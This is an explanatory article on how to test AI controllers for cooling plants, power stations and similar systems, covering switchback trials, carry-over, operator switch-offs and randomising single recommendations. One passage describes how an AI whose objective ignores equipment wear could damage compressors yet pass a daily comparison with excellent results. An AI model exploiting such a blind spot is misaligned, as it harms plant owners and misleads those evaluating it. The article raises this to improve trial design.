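*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials that DeepMind and Google ran with the building-equipment company Trane. They tested BCOOLER, a successor to Google's data-centre system, at two cooling plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER chose new settings every five minutes, though the building's control system could modify an action that failed its safety checks. Usual practice was a rule-based controller rather than a person.

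The two controllers alternated daily for three months. The researchers dropped the first two hours after every handover, when the previous controller's choices could still affect the plant. They sorted the remaining hours into bands of outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each band, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each band. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

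An operator might have refused one of BCOOLER's tactics. In some situations, it made the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers, colder than the usual controller did. This takes more power in the towers, but the chillers then run more efficiently and the plant uses less energy overall. The trial tested the tactic fairly because nobody chose when to allow it. The 9 and 13 percent results are for the whole strategy, though, so they don't show how much this tactic contributed.

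The team had also retuned the usual controller before the trials. A before-and-after comparison would have included that improvement in the AI's savings, but these trials compared BCOOLER with the retuned controller. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more at an average plant. That is probably true, but an owner could get some of the extra saving just by retuning the usual controller.

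The researchers give no margin of error for the headline savings. Adjusting for outdoor temperature is safe, but adjusting for load may not be, because the AI might affect it. If the AI supplied slightly warmer water and the building drew less cooling as a result, a comparison within load bands would miss part of the saving. BCOOLER did better in cool weather and at low load, so its savings would probably be smaller in a hot summer. The savings grew during the trial, and the researchers can't tell whether this came from better learning, software fixes or autumn weather.

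Tight operating constraints can hide good advice, much as refusals do. Several times, the team found that the usual controller had taken actions that BCOOLER would also have taken if its constraints had allowed them. They worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

### Full adoption with nothing to compare it to

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested a system that recommends fuel and air settings for coal-fired power stations in China. Operators followed its recommendations for 1 to 1.5 hours at a time. At the Nanning station, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points at three levels of output. Three further tests at the Langfang station gave maximum gains of 0.51 to 0.65 points. A half-point gain at a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

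The operators did what the software recommended, so selective adoption wasn't an issue here. But each gain is measured from the efficiency at the start of the test, so anything else that changed during the hour counts as an effect of the advice, including coal quality and air temperature, which both affect combustion. The Langfang tests all took place between about 14:00 and 16:30, so a regular afternoon pattern could have contributed to every gain measured there.

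Reporting the maximum adds further bias. Suppose efficiency only fluctuates randomly around a constant level, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points and independent readings every five minutes. The highest of the next 12 readings will exceed the starting value by about 0.33 points on average, even if the advice has no effect.

Other measurements did improve. In one test, unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56 to 0.38 percent, and in another the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1°C, so the advice may well have worked. To find out how well, the stations could have chosen some afternoons at random for usual practice and measured the same hour in the same way on those afternoons.

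### Strict alternation or a coin toss?

Strictly alternating days between the AI and usual practice, as in the BCOOLER trials, spreads slow changes in the weather and equipment evenly over both. Because a week has seven days, each weekday goes to the AI one week and to usual practice the next, so differences between weekdays also balance out.

Alternating days between the AI and usual practice fails if the plant has a two-day cycle of its own, such as a filter that staff clean every other day. The schedule is also easy to predict. A crew that knows tomorrow is assigned to the AI might put off a difficult chiller restart until then, or hurry to finish it today. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, call this problem *anticipation*. It is much harder for the crew to shift work this way if a coin toss decides each period and they learn the result only when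 the period starts.

In a short trial, tossing a coin for each day can split the days unevenly between the AI and usual practice. Only 23 percent of 12-day trials would give each six days, and one may get most of the cool weather. A good compromise is to pair similar days and toss a coin to decide which day of each pair goes to the AI. The table shows an invented trial of this kind.

| Pair of days | Energy under usual practice (MWh) | Energy under the AI (MWh) | Saving (MWh) |
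|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 106 | 6 |
| 2 | 118 | 115 | 3 |
| 3 | 131 | 123 | 8 |
| 4 | 109 | 110 | −1 |
| 5 | 124 | 119 | 5 |
| 6 | 105 | 102 | 3 |
| Average | 116.5 | 112.5 | 4 |

Energy use varies a lot between pairs, mostly because of the weather, but much less within a pair. The standard error of the average saving is 1.3 MWh if the analyst compares the days within each pair and 5.1 MWh if the analyst treats the 12 days as unrelated.

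The coin tosses also provide a test that doesn't depend on a model of the weather or the plant. If the AI made no difference on any day, each day would have used the same energy under either controller, and the tosses would only have decided which column each number went into. There are $2^6=64$ ways the six tosses could have fallen. The analyst calculates the average saving for each of them and counts how many are at least as large as 4 MWh. Only two are: the schedule that actually happened and the one that swaps the fourth pair. The p-value is therefore 2/64, or about 3 percent. (Counting equally large losses as well doubles it to 6 percent.)

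This method, called *re-randomisation*, doesn't work with strict alternation. Even if a coin toss decides whether the AI or usual practice goes first, there are only two possible schedules, so the p-value can't fall below one half however long the trial runs. An analyst of an alternating trial has to assume that no hidden pattern in the plant matches the schedule. That assumption is usually reasonable for a cooling plant.

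### Thousands of readings, a few dozen assignments

BCOOLER's sensors produced about 300 sets of readings a day. Three months of this data contain less information than the number of readings suggests, because readings from the same day share the same weather, occupancy and equipment faults. If the correlation between readings from any two hours of a day is 0.5, 24 hourly readings carry about as much information as two independent ones. Treating all 24 as independent would then make the margin of error 3.5 times too narrow.

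Bojinov and colleagues stress that the precision of a switchback experiment depends on the number of assignments. In Liu and Zhong's example, a ride-hailing company that tests two fares on 20,000 requests in blocks of 1,000 has only 20 independent assignments.

Testing a controller for a month can leave its savings very uncertain. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of two heat pump controllers, each run for a month in the same occupied house in Indiana. One planned ahead with an engineered model and used 18.1 percent less heating energy than a constant thermostat setting (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9). The other learned more of its behaviour from data and saved 20.9 percent (2.6 to 38.3). The first alternated with the constant setting, but the second ran in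 a later winter, so its estimated saving depends more on the correction for weather. The second also kept the house cooler, which probably explains some of its saving, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

A company with several similar plants can collect data faster by running some of them on the AI each day while the others follow usual practice. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) proposes redrawing the assignments when the two groups differ too much on measured conditions. This makes the estimated effect more precise if those conditions predict the outcome.

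### How long should each period be?

Shorter periods give more assignments, but the lingering effects of the previous controller then take up a larger share of each period. Statisticians have worried about this *carry-over* since at least 1939, when William Cochran discussed it, according to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025). Dropping the first two hours of data after each handover removes 8 percent of a day-long period but 25 percent of an eight-hour shift.

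Carry-over can bias the result in either direction. If the AI leaves the building well cooled at midnight, usual practice needs less energy the next morning, and the AI looks worse than it is. If the AI lets a cold-water tank run down before midnight, the next controller has to refill it, and the AI looks better than it is. Dropping the hours after the handover would then make things worse, because the plant uses energy to refill the tank during those hours. Engineers should therefore record how much heat or cold is stored at each handover and account for the difference when calculating the energy bill.

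Liu and Zhong offer a test for how long carry-over lasts. The analyst checks whether assignments more than, for example, one hour old still affect the outcome, then tries longer delays until the data show no sign of an effect. This gives only a lower limit on how long carry-over lasts, because a small trial can easily miss a weak effect. Their main test then uses only stretches that ran entirely under one controller and leaves out the start of each. The analyst must fix the boundaries of the stretches before seeing the assignments or the results.

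People can also carry effects from one period to the next, as Google's operators did when they learned to spread the cooling load. BCOOLER was compared with a rule-based controller, which couldn't learn in this way.

Some actions are too slow to test by switching daily between the AI and usual practice. The BCOOLER team left out the order in which the chillers take turns, because the plant could change it only every few weeks. Wear is even harder to detect with daily switching. If the AI damages a compressor on its own days, the compressor will also run badly on the other days, and the comparison will show no difference. An AI whose objective ignores wear could therefore pass a daily trial with excellent results. Engineers can partly protect against this by counting a cause of wear, such as compressor starts, separately for each period.

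Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Darmstadt tested a learning controller on the heating network of a research factory. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* reports how long the network's gas engines ran between starts, along with costs, emissions and supply temperature. In simulation, the learning controller was cheaper than the usual rules, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. In the real factory, it was more expensive, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the supply fell short of its target temperature by 3.5 degrees instead of 1.1. The engines ran for similar times between starts in the factory, 10.8 hours with the learning controller and 11.2 with the usual rules, compared with 4.4 and 15.6 in simulation.

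The researchers controlled the factory's demand for heat, so both controllers faced the same task. But each ran for only three days and started from a different state, so the small difference in cost could be due to chance. The trial is stronger evidence against relying on the simulator than against the controller. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, describes a controller built by Silvestri and colleagues that moved more successfully from simulation to a real building. Over a two-month cooling season, it improved temperature control by 68 percent over the best rule-based controller without using more energy.

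### The missing cases at Maastricht

A good schedule doesn't help if the analyst later removes cases from one group. This seems to have happened in the 2021 contrail trial at Maastricht, whose control centre directs high-altitude traffic over the Benelux countries and north-west Germany. On odd dates, controllers told aircraft to climb or descend by up to 2,000 feet where the forecast predicted lasting contrails, and on even dates they took no action. Researchers then checked satellite images of each sector at four set hours every evening.

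*Operational Live-Trial for Contrail Prevention at the Maastricht Upper Area Control* (Ehrmanntraut, Sitova and colleagues) reports that when contrails were forecast, they appeared in 44.9 percent of cases on days without action and 21.7 percent on days with action. *Can we successfully avoid persistent contrails by small altitude adjustments of flights* (Sausen, Hofer and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the trial succeeded at a significance level of 97.5 percent.

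The first percentage comes from 985 cases and the second from only 23. Since the days alternated, the forecast should have predicted contrails about equally often on both kinds of day. Judging from the cases in which it predicted none, the action days should have had about 1,100 cases, so about 98 percent are missing. Ehrmanntraut and colleagues explain that in many cases the controllers couldn't move every aircraft, or the humid layer was too thick to avoid. The remaining 23 cases therefore probably had less traffic and thinner humid layers, and such cases might well produce fewer contrails even if nobody moved an aircraft.

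Alternating the dates seems to have balanced the two groups. Where the forecast predicted no contrails, they appeared in 10.3 percent of cases without action and 9.1 percent with action, a difference that chance could easily produce. Comparing all odd dates with all even dates would have kept this balance but shown almost no effect, because controllers moved only 212 aircraft in nine months. If they prevented contrails in 23 percent of the 23 cases, that is about five of the 5,796 cases examined on odd dates.

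The significance level also depends on the cases being independent, but neighbouring sectors on the same evening share the same weather. The trial showed that controllers can make these changes in live traffic, but it is weak evidence of how many contrails the changes prevent.

### When operators switch the AI off

At a real plant, operators must be able to take control back, and they will mostly do so when conditions are bad. Suppose the AI has no effect. Each day has 20 calm hours, which use 100 units of energy each, and 4 disturbed hours, which use 120 each. On days assigned to the AI, operators switch it off in the disturbed hours.

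| How the analyst counts the hours after a switch-off | AI | Usual practice | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As part of the AI's day | 103.3 | 103.3 | 0 |
| Not at all | 100 | 103.3 | 3.3 |
| As usual practice | 100 | 105.7 | 5.7 |

Only the first method, which is the contrail trial's intention-to-treat comparison applied to days instead of flights, gives the right answer. Bojinov and colleagues' methods assume that every period runs as assigned, so a plant where the AI is often switched off can't use them to estimate the effect of uninterrupted AI control.

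Lademann and colleagues used the first method. When a storage tank's temperature left the permitted range, the usual rules took over from the learning controller until the temperature was back in range. The researchers kept these episodes in the learning controller's results. BCOOLER also sometimes lost control of a plant, which in some cases helped the team discover faulty data.

Rules for dropping incomplete days need similar caution. In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues dropped days on which a single controller ran for less than 20 hours. This does not bias the comparison if the interruptions were unrelated to how well the controller was performing, but it favours a controller that people interrupt when it performs badly.

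Postponing a period can do the same damage and is harder to spot. In the example with paired days, suppose the manager had seen a heatwave coming on the AI's day in the fourth pair and called off that day. The average saving would then be 5 MWh over the other five pairs, instead of 4 MWh over all six. If a period must move, the manager should postpone the whole pair, and decide to do so before anyone knows which day belongs to the AI. A manager who can end the trial at any time may also stop after a good week. Sankar and colleagues fixed the dates of their contrail trial in advance and didn't extend it when dispatchers released fewer plans than the airline had hoped.

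Engineers may also want to improve the AI during the trial. In the building experiment reported in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the official test began on 13 February, and the researchers updated the controller on 7 and 13 March. Updates are acceptable if the aim is to evaluate the AI together with the engineers who maintain it. But an analyst who then counts only the days after the last update leaves out the AI's worst days.

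Analysing each period as assigned measures the combined effect of the AI and the operators' right to switch it off. At the invented cooling plant, operators who switched the AI off at every chiller restart would prevent all the harm it does there, and the trial would show a saving of 6 kWh per hour instead of the zero it would show if the AI stayed on. The higher figure applies to a plant that keeps the switch and the people who know when to use it, but not to one that removes them. The trial's report should list every time the AI was switched off, with the time, cause, duration, plant conditions and the settings the AI was proposing.

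## How can single recommendations be tested without leaving the choice to the operator?

A trial can test single recommendations by letting operators decide as usual, recording each decision, and only then choosing at random whether to follow the recommendation. This design, which can be called *record-then-randomise*, can show which recommendations were good and whether operators were right to refuse some of them. Following the AI for whole days measures only the value of the complete strategy.

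### The decision comes before the draw

Every recommendation goes through the same steps:

1. The AI makes a recommendation, and the software stores it with the state of the plant.
2. The operator records whether they accept or reject it, why, and what they would do instead (the intended action).
3. The operator and the software check that both actions are safe and lie within the operating envelope. If either fails the check, the case leaves the trial and the operator acts as usual.
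4. A random draw picks the recommendation or the intended action, and the operator or the control system carries it out.

The safety check must come before the draw. If operators knew the result first, they could find safety problems mainly when the draw had selected the AI's recommendation. The trial would then lose cases from one group only, as the Maastricht contrail trial seems to have done. If operators exclude cases before the draw, both groups lose the same kinds of case.

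An operator's intended action is hard to record when they accept the advice, because they have no competing plan. As with the cooling plant's log, it is better to ask operators for their own setting before the recommendation appears. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* describes people's responses to advice by the decision they would make without it and whether they comply with it. Asking first lets the log record both, whereas an ordinary log contains only the resulting action.

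### Four hundred recommendations

Suppose an adviser issues 400 recommendations, and operators accept 300 and reject 100. Following an accepted recommendation gains 1 unit compared with the action the operator intended. Following a rejected one would gain 3 units at one plant and lose 2 at another.

| | Average gain from following only accepted advice | Average gain from following all advice |
|---|---|---|
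| Rejected advice worth 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Rejected advice worth −2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The first plant loses half of the possible gain because its operators can refuse recommendations. But at the second plant, following every recommendation would reduce the gain the adviser now delivers by two thirds.

A cautious version of the trial randomises only the recommendations that operators accept, so nobody has to do anything they object to. Operators carry out about 150 of them and take their own intended action in the other 150 cases. The difference between the two groups is 1 unit, free of selection bias. But the result is the same at both plants, so it can't help a manager decide whether to close the loop.

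The cautious version can still be much smaller than a trial that randomises offers, because refused cases no longer dilute the comparison. In the contrail trial, dispatchers released 15.4 percent of the plans, and detecting a 3-point effect would have taken about 7,200 flights. Suppose dispatchers had instead marked the plans they were willing to release, and each marked flight had then been randomly assigned either the contrail plan or the ordinary one. The trial would have needed only about 170 marked plans, which dispatchers could have found by reviewing about 1,100 flights. This assumes that knowing about the draw would not have changed how willing they were to release plans.

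The bolder version also randomises the rejected recommendations that lie within the operating envelope. If half of them are followed and half are not, the analyst compares 50 cases with 50. With a standard deviation of 5 units between cases, the standard error of the difference is 1 unit, so the analyst could easily distinguish a gain of 3 from a loss of 2.

At the second plant, the bolder version carries out 50 harmful recommendations and loses 100 units. An uneven draw reduces that loss. If the draw selects the AI's recommendation only one time in five, the plant carries out 20 of the rejected recommendations and loses 40 units, while the standard error rises only from 1 to 1.25. The car-parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* also used an uneven split, following the software in 15 percent of stores.

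If accepted and rejected advice have different chances in the draw, the analyst must make the comparison within each group and then weight the results by the groups' shares, here 75 and 25 percent. Pooling the cases would bring back selection bias, because rejected recommendations would be more common among the cases where the operator won the draw.

The recorded reasons can show which kinds of refusal help, not just whether refusals help on average. Suppose that at the first plant, operators rejected 60 recommendations because they looked wrong and 40 because of a specific fault, such as a worn pump. Following each of the 60 would gain 7 units and following each of the 40 would lose 3, so the average across all 100 is still a gain of 3. Following everything except the 40 refused because of a fault would gain an average of (300 + 420) ÷ 400, or 1.8 units, which is more than the gain from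 either following everything or leaving all refusals in place.

### Snowstorms in Wyoming

Cloud seeding is a precedent for randomising only after a case has been judged suitable. Seeding releases silver iodide particles into clouds whose water is still liquid below freezing, in the hope that ice crystals will form on the particles and fall as snow. Natural snowfall varies by much more than seeding is likely to add, and a forecaster who chose when to seed would choose promising storms. In a randomised experiment, the forecaster therefore has to declare a storm suitable before learning whether it will be seeded.

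*Evaluation of the Wyoming Winter Orographic Cloud Seeding Program* (Breed, Pocernich and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in two neighbouring mountain ranges, the Medicine Bow and the Sierra Madre. A case qualified only if the temperature, wind direction and liquid water in the clouds were suitable in both ranges at once. One range was then picked at random and seeded for four hours, while the other served as the comparison. A four-hour gap followed each case to let the silver iodide clear.

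Snowfall in the Medicine Bow and Sierra Madre ranges had a correlation of about 0.6, so comparing them removed much of the variation between storms. A plant with two similar production lines could pair them in the same way. Contamination is a risk in both cases. Instruments in the Medicine Bow range often detected silver iodide from the Sierra Madre, and a changed setting on one production line could affect the steam or cooling water of the other, which would make the measured difference too small.

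The experiment also shows how slowly suitable cases can accumulate. The team expected 60 to 70 cases each winter and thought it would need about 358 to detect a 10 percent increase in snowfall. Only 35 to 40 cases per winter qualified, largely because the forecast had left out one of the temperature requirements. Snowfall varied less than expected, which lowered the number needed to about 209. But after six years, the team had only 118 cases to analyse, too few to show whether seeding worked.

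This precedent supports only the cautious version of the plant trial. Declaring a storm suitable is like accepting a recommendation. The experiment never seeded storms that forecasters had ruled out, so its result couldn't show whether any of those storms were suitable.

### What an intention reveals

An operator's intention can contain information that no sensor records. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with an imaginary casino that has two slot machines. Without realising it, players choose a machine according to whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The casino knows this and sets the machines to pay less to players who follow their inclination.

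| Player and lights | Machine the player chooses | Chance of winning on it | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | First | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Second | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk, not blinking | Second | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk, blinking | First | 20% | 40% |
| Average | | 15% | 45% |

The law requires a payout rate of 30 percent. Inspectors pay players to use a machine chosen at random, and both machines pass because these players win exactly 30 percent of the time on each. Players who choose for themselves win 15 percent of the time on either machine. Neither comparison gives a reason to prefer one machine, yet players who always switched from the machine they were about to choose to the other one would win 45 percent of the time.

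In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm that didn't use the player's intention did no better than guessing, winning about 150 fewer times than the best possible play. When the algorithm could use the intention, the shortfall was about 11 wins, and it fell to about one when the algorithm also started with records of ordinary play. The casino is invented and deliberately rigged against the player, so these numbers don't indicate how much a plant would gain. But a randomised trial can discard useful information if nobody asks the participants what they were about to do.

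In some cases, an analyst can work out the average value of refused advice without overruling anyone. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, give a formula for combining a randomised trial with records of what people choose for themselves. For an adviser with adoption rate $p$, it amounts to

$$\text{gain per rejected recommendation}=\frac{\text{gain from following all advice}-\text{gain from offering it}}{1-p}$$

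In the trial of whole days at the invented cooling plant, following every recommendation saves nothing, while in the trial of offers, offering recommendations saves 4 kWh per hour. Operators adopt 40 percent of the recommendations, so following the rejected ones must save (0 − 4) ÷ 0.6, or −6.7 kWh per hour, which means the operators were right, on average, to reject them.

This calculation needs two trials with the same mix of situations and the same usual practice, and it assumes that an offer changes nothing unless the operator adopts it. Errors from both trials carry into the answer, and dividing by the share of refusals magnifies them. The calculation also gives only one average, so it couldn't separate the cases with worn pumps from those where the advice merely looked wrong.

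Stensrud and colleagues also work out how to use an operator's intentions once a trial has measured their value. In their example, a doctor says whether they would admit a patient to intensive care. If admission helps similar patients regardless of the doctor's answer, the algorithm should admit them. If it helps the patients the doctor would admit and harms the others, the doctor should decide. If the reverse is true, the best rule is to do the opposite of what the doctor intends.

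On average, this rule does at least as well as either the algorithm or the doctor alone, because it can always copy whichever is better. This is guaranteed only if the rule is based on the true effects, and a rule estimated from a small trial could do worse. Doing the opposite can make sense, and Stensrud and colleagues see a historical example in the work of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis. In their account, women expected to have difficult births went to prestigious teaching wards, where doctors coming from autopsies with unwashed hands infected them.

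Full automation leaves no operator to state their intentions, which is a drawback if those intentions turn out to be valuable. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, consider a compromise in which the system consults a person for only a limited time, such as 10 percent of a car journey. A cooling plant could run automatically in steady weather and consult the operator before each chiller restart.

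They also point out that people change their minds while deliberating, so only the last choice before the interruption counts as the intention. A plant should therefore let operators revise their answers until the draw and keep the final version.

### Rules to settle before the first case

Operators can veto a recommendation to remove it before the draw, but one they merely reject must stay in the trial. If they may veto anything they dislike, they can veto every recommendation they would otherwise reject. The bolder trial would then include only recommendations they accept, as the cautious one does.

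The plant therefore needs a closed list of grounds for a veto, which might include an active alarm, a known equipment fault, a failed sensor, or people working near the machine. An operator who only thinks a recommendation looks wrong would have reason to reject it, but not to veto it. The list can't cover every danger, so operators must remain free to stop anything they believe is unsafe and explain why afterwards. Engineers can then add a new ground to the list for future cases. If an operator stops an action after the draw, the case stays in its assigned group, just as a day assigned to the AI still counts as the AI's day even if the AI is switched off.

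Operators should also have a time limit for responding to each recommendation, perhaps five minutes. Without one, they could wait to see how conditions in the plant change and accept the advice only once it looks safe. Recommendations that expire should leave the trial before the draw, and the final report should state how many did.

An edited recommendation should count as a rejection, with the edited setting as the operator's intended action. The analyst can then use the draw to compare the original recommendation with the edited one and see whether the edit improved it. The analyst should report edits separately, though, because this comparison isn't with usual practice.

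Before the trial starts, its managers should also choose the main outcome, when to measure it, how many cases to collect and how to compare them. At least one outcome should be something the AI doesn't maximise, such as the number of compressor starts. The managers should limit the number of comparisons, because five reasons for rejection and four outcomes make 20, and on average one of those would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. Breed and colleagues fixed their main test in advance. When they checked their assumptions after two winters, they did not use the results to change the design.

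The managers must also decide what counts as one recommendation. At Bagdad, for example, running the mill faster worked only if the mine also supplied more ore. When changes depend on each other like this, a single draw should cover the whole package.

Long sequences of decisions need a different trial design. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) describes a trial in which people make their own decisions until a random draw brings them into the experiment, which then randomises each remaining step. People's intentions before that point are easy to record because they are acting on them. But the number of possible treatment sequences grows quickly, and with three yes-or-no decisions the design has 15 arms, compared with 8 in a conventional trial that randomises every step.

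### Will operators answer honestly?

Laurendeau and colleagues note that people have little reason to state, or even think about, an intention they can't carry out. Their answers may become less reliable after the system has repeatedly overruled them. An operator tired of losing the draw might click "reject" without reading, or report a nonexistent fault to use a veto.

The uneven draw also helps here. If the AI's recommendation is used only one time in five after a rejection, the operator's choice takes effect the other four times, so the operator has a reason to answer carefully. In those cases, the software can check whether the operator carried out the action they recorded. Managers can also look for unusual patterns. If one crew vetoes 5 percent of recommendations and another vetoes 40 percent in similar conditions, the difference probably comes from the crews rather than the pumps.

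Careless answers don't create selection bias, because operators give them before the draw, which makes them equally common in both groups. But they do make the result harder to interpret. If half of the reported "faults" are invented, the measured value of advice refused because of a fault will be an average over real faults and excuses.

The results may not last, either. Stensrud and colleagues warn that people may decide differently once they know how an algorithm will use their answers or have seen the results of a study. If a trial shows that operators are usually wrong to refuse advice because it looks wrong, some may start to give worn pumps as their reason instead. A rule that overrides refusals made for the first reason but accepts those made for the second would then stop working. The questions could also change usual practice during the trial, since operators may think harder about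 a plan if they have to write it down.

### Who is responsible for a coin toss?

Operators who are responsible for safety can't be expected to do something they consider dangerous because a random draw selected it. They should therefore say separately whether they would choose the recommended action and whether they think it is safe to try. An operator may well think colder condenser water wastes power without thinking it will damage anything. Refused advice enters the draw only if the operator considers it safe.

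Managers should also take responsibility in advance for any losses from the actions that the draw selects. The managers at Bagdad took such a risk when they ordered the faster feed rate, but they did it only once, on a day they chose. If they had used a draw to choose among several suitable mornings, they could have compared the morning with the faster rate to the others.

In some occupations, even this may not be possible. An airline, for example, might have to limit the trial to plans that both the dispatcher and the captain are willing to fly. This is the cautious version again, and it would not show whether the refused plans were any good.

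### Small steps towards refused advice

Separating recommendations that operators dislike from those they think are dangerous won't help with recommendations they consider both wrong and unsafe, which may need testing most.

Engineers can test such a recommendation in stages. Suppose the AI wants the condenser water 4 degrees colder than usual. The first stage could test 1 degree for an hour, with an automatic return to the old setting if any reading approaches its limit. If that goes well, the next stage could test 2 degrees, and so on. The best changes to start with are ones the plant can quickly undo, such as a new pump speed or water temperature, rather than a shutdown that takes two days to reverse.

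The plan should include a rule for moving to the next stage, so that the decision doesn't depend on enthusiasm or nervousness. A plant might require 50 trials of a step without a serious problem, but a problem that occurs in 6 percent of cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of never appearing in those trials. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent with the same confidence takes about 300 trials without the problem.

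Small steps are better for testing safety than for testing value. If a quarter of the change brings a quarter of the benefit, detecting that benefit takes 16 times as many cases as detecting the full one. The benefit may also appear only near the full change. A disappointing result at 1 degree is therefore weak evidence against the full 4 degrees. Engineers should judge the value of the advice at the largest step they have found to be safe.

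People sometimes hand over control in stages even when a trial doesn't plan for it. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial by Poller and colleagues that compared doctors with a computer program at choosing doses of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. For 79 percent of the patients assigned to the computer, doctors chose the doses for the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for them to trust it. Blood clotting still stayed on target better in the computer group. But the trial compared doctors alone with doctors followed by a computer, so it doesn't show how the program would have managed the first three weeks.

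Some recommendations can't be tested this way. No responsible engineer would let a random draw push a boiler past its pressure limit to find out whether the limit is too strict. Like daily switching, a trial of single recommendations also can't detect slow wear on equipment, and it is unlikely to include the rare emergencies in which a closed-loop system could do the most harm.

Engineers should, however, check where each limit in the operating envelope comes from. A pressure limit follows from the strength of the steel, but Bagdad's minimum stockpile rested on an untested belief. If a trial's envelope includes limits based on untested beliefs, it may exclude the AI's most valuable recommendations before the draw.
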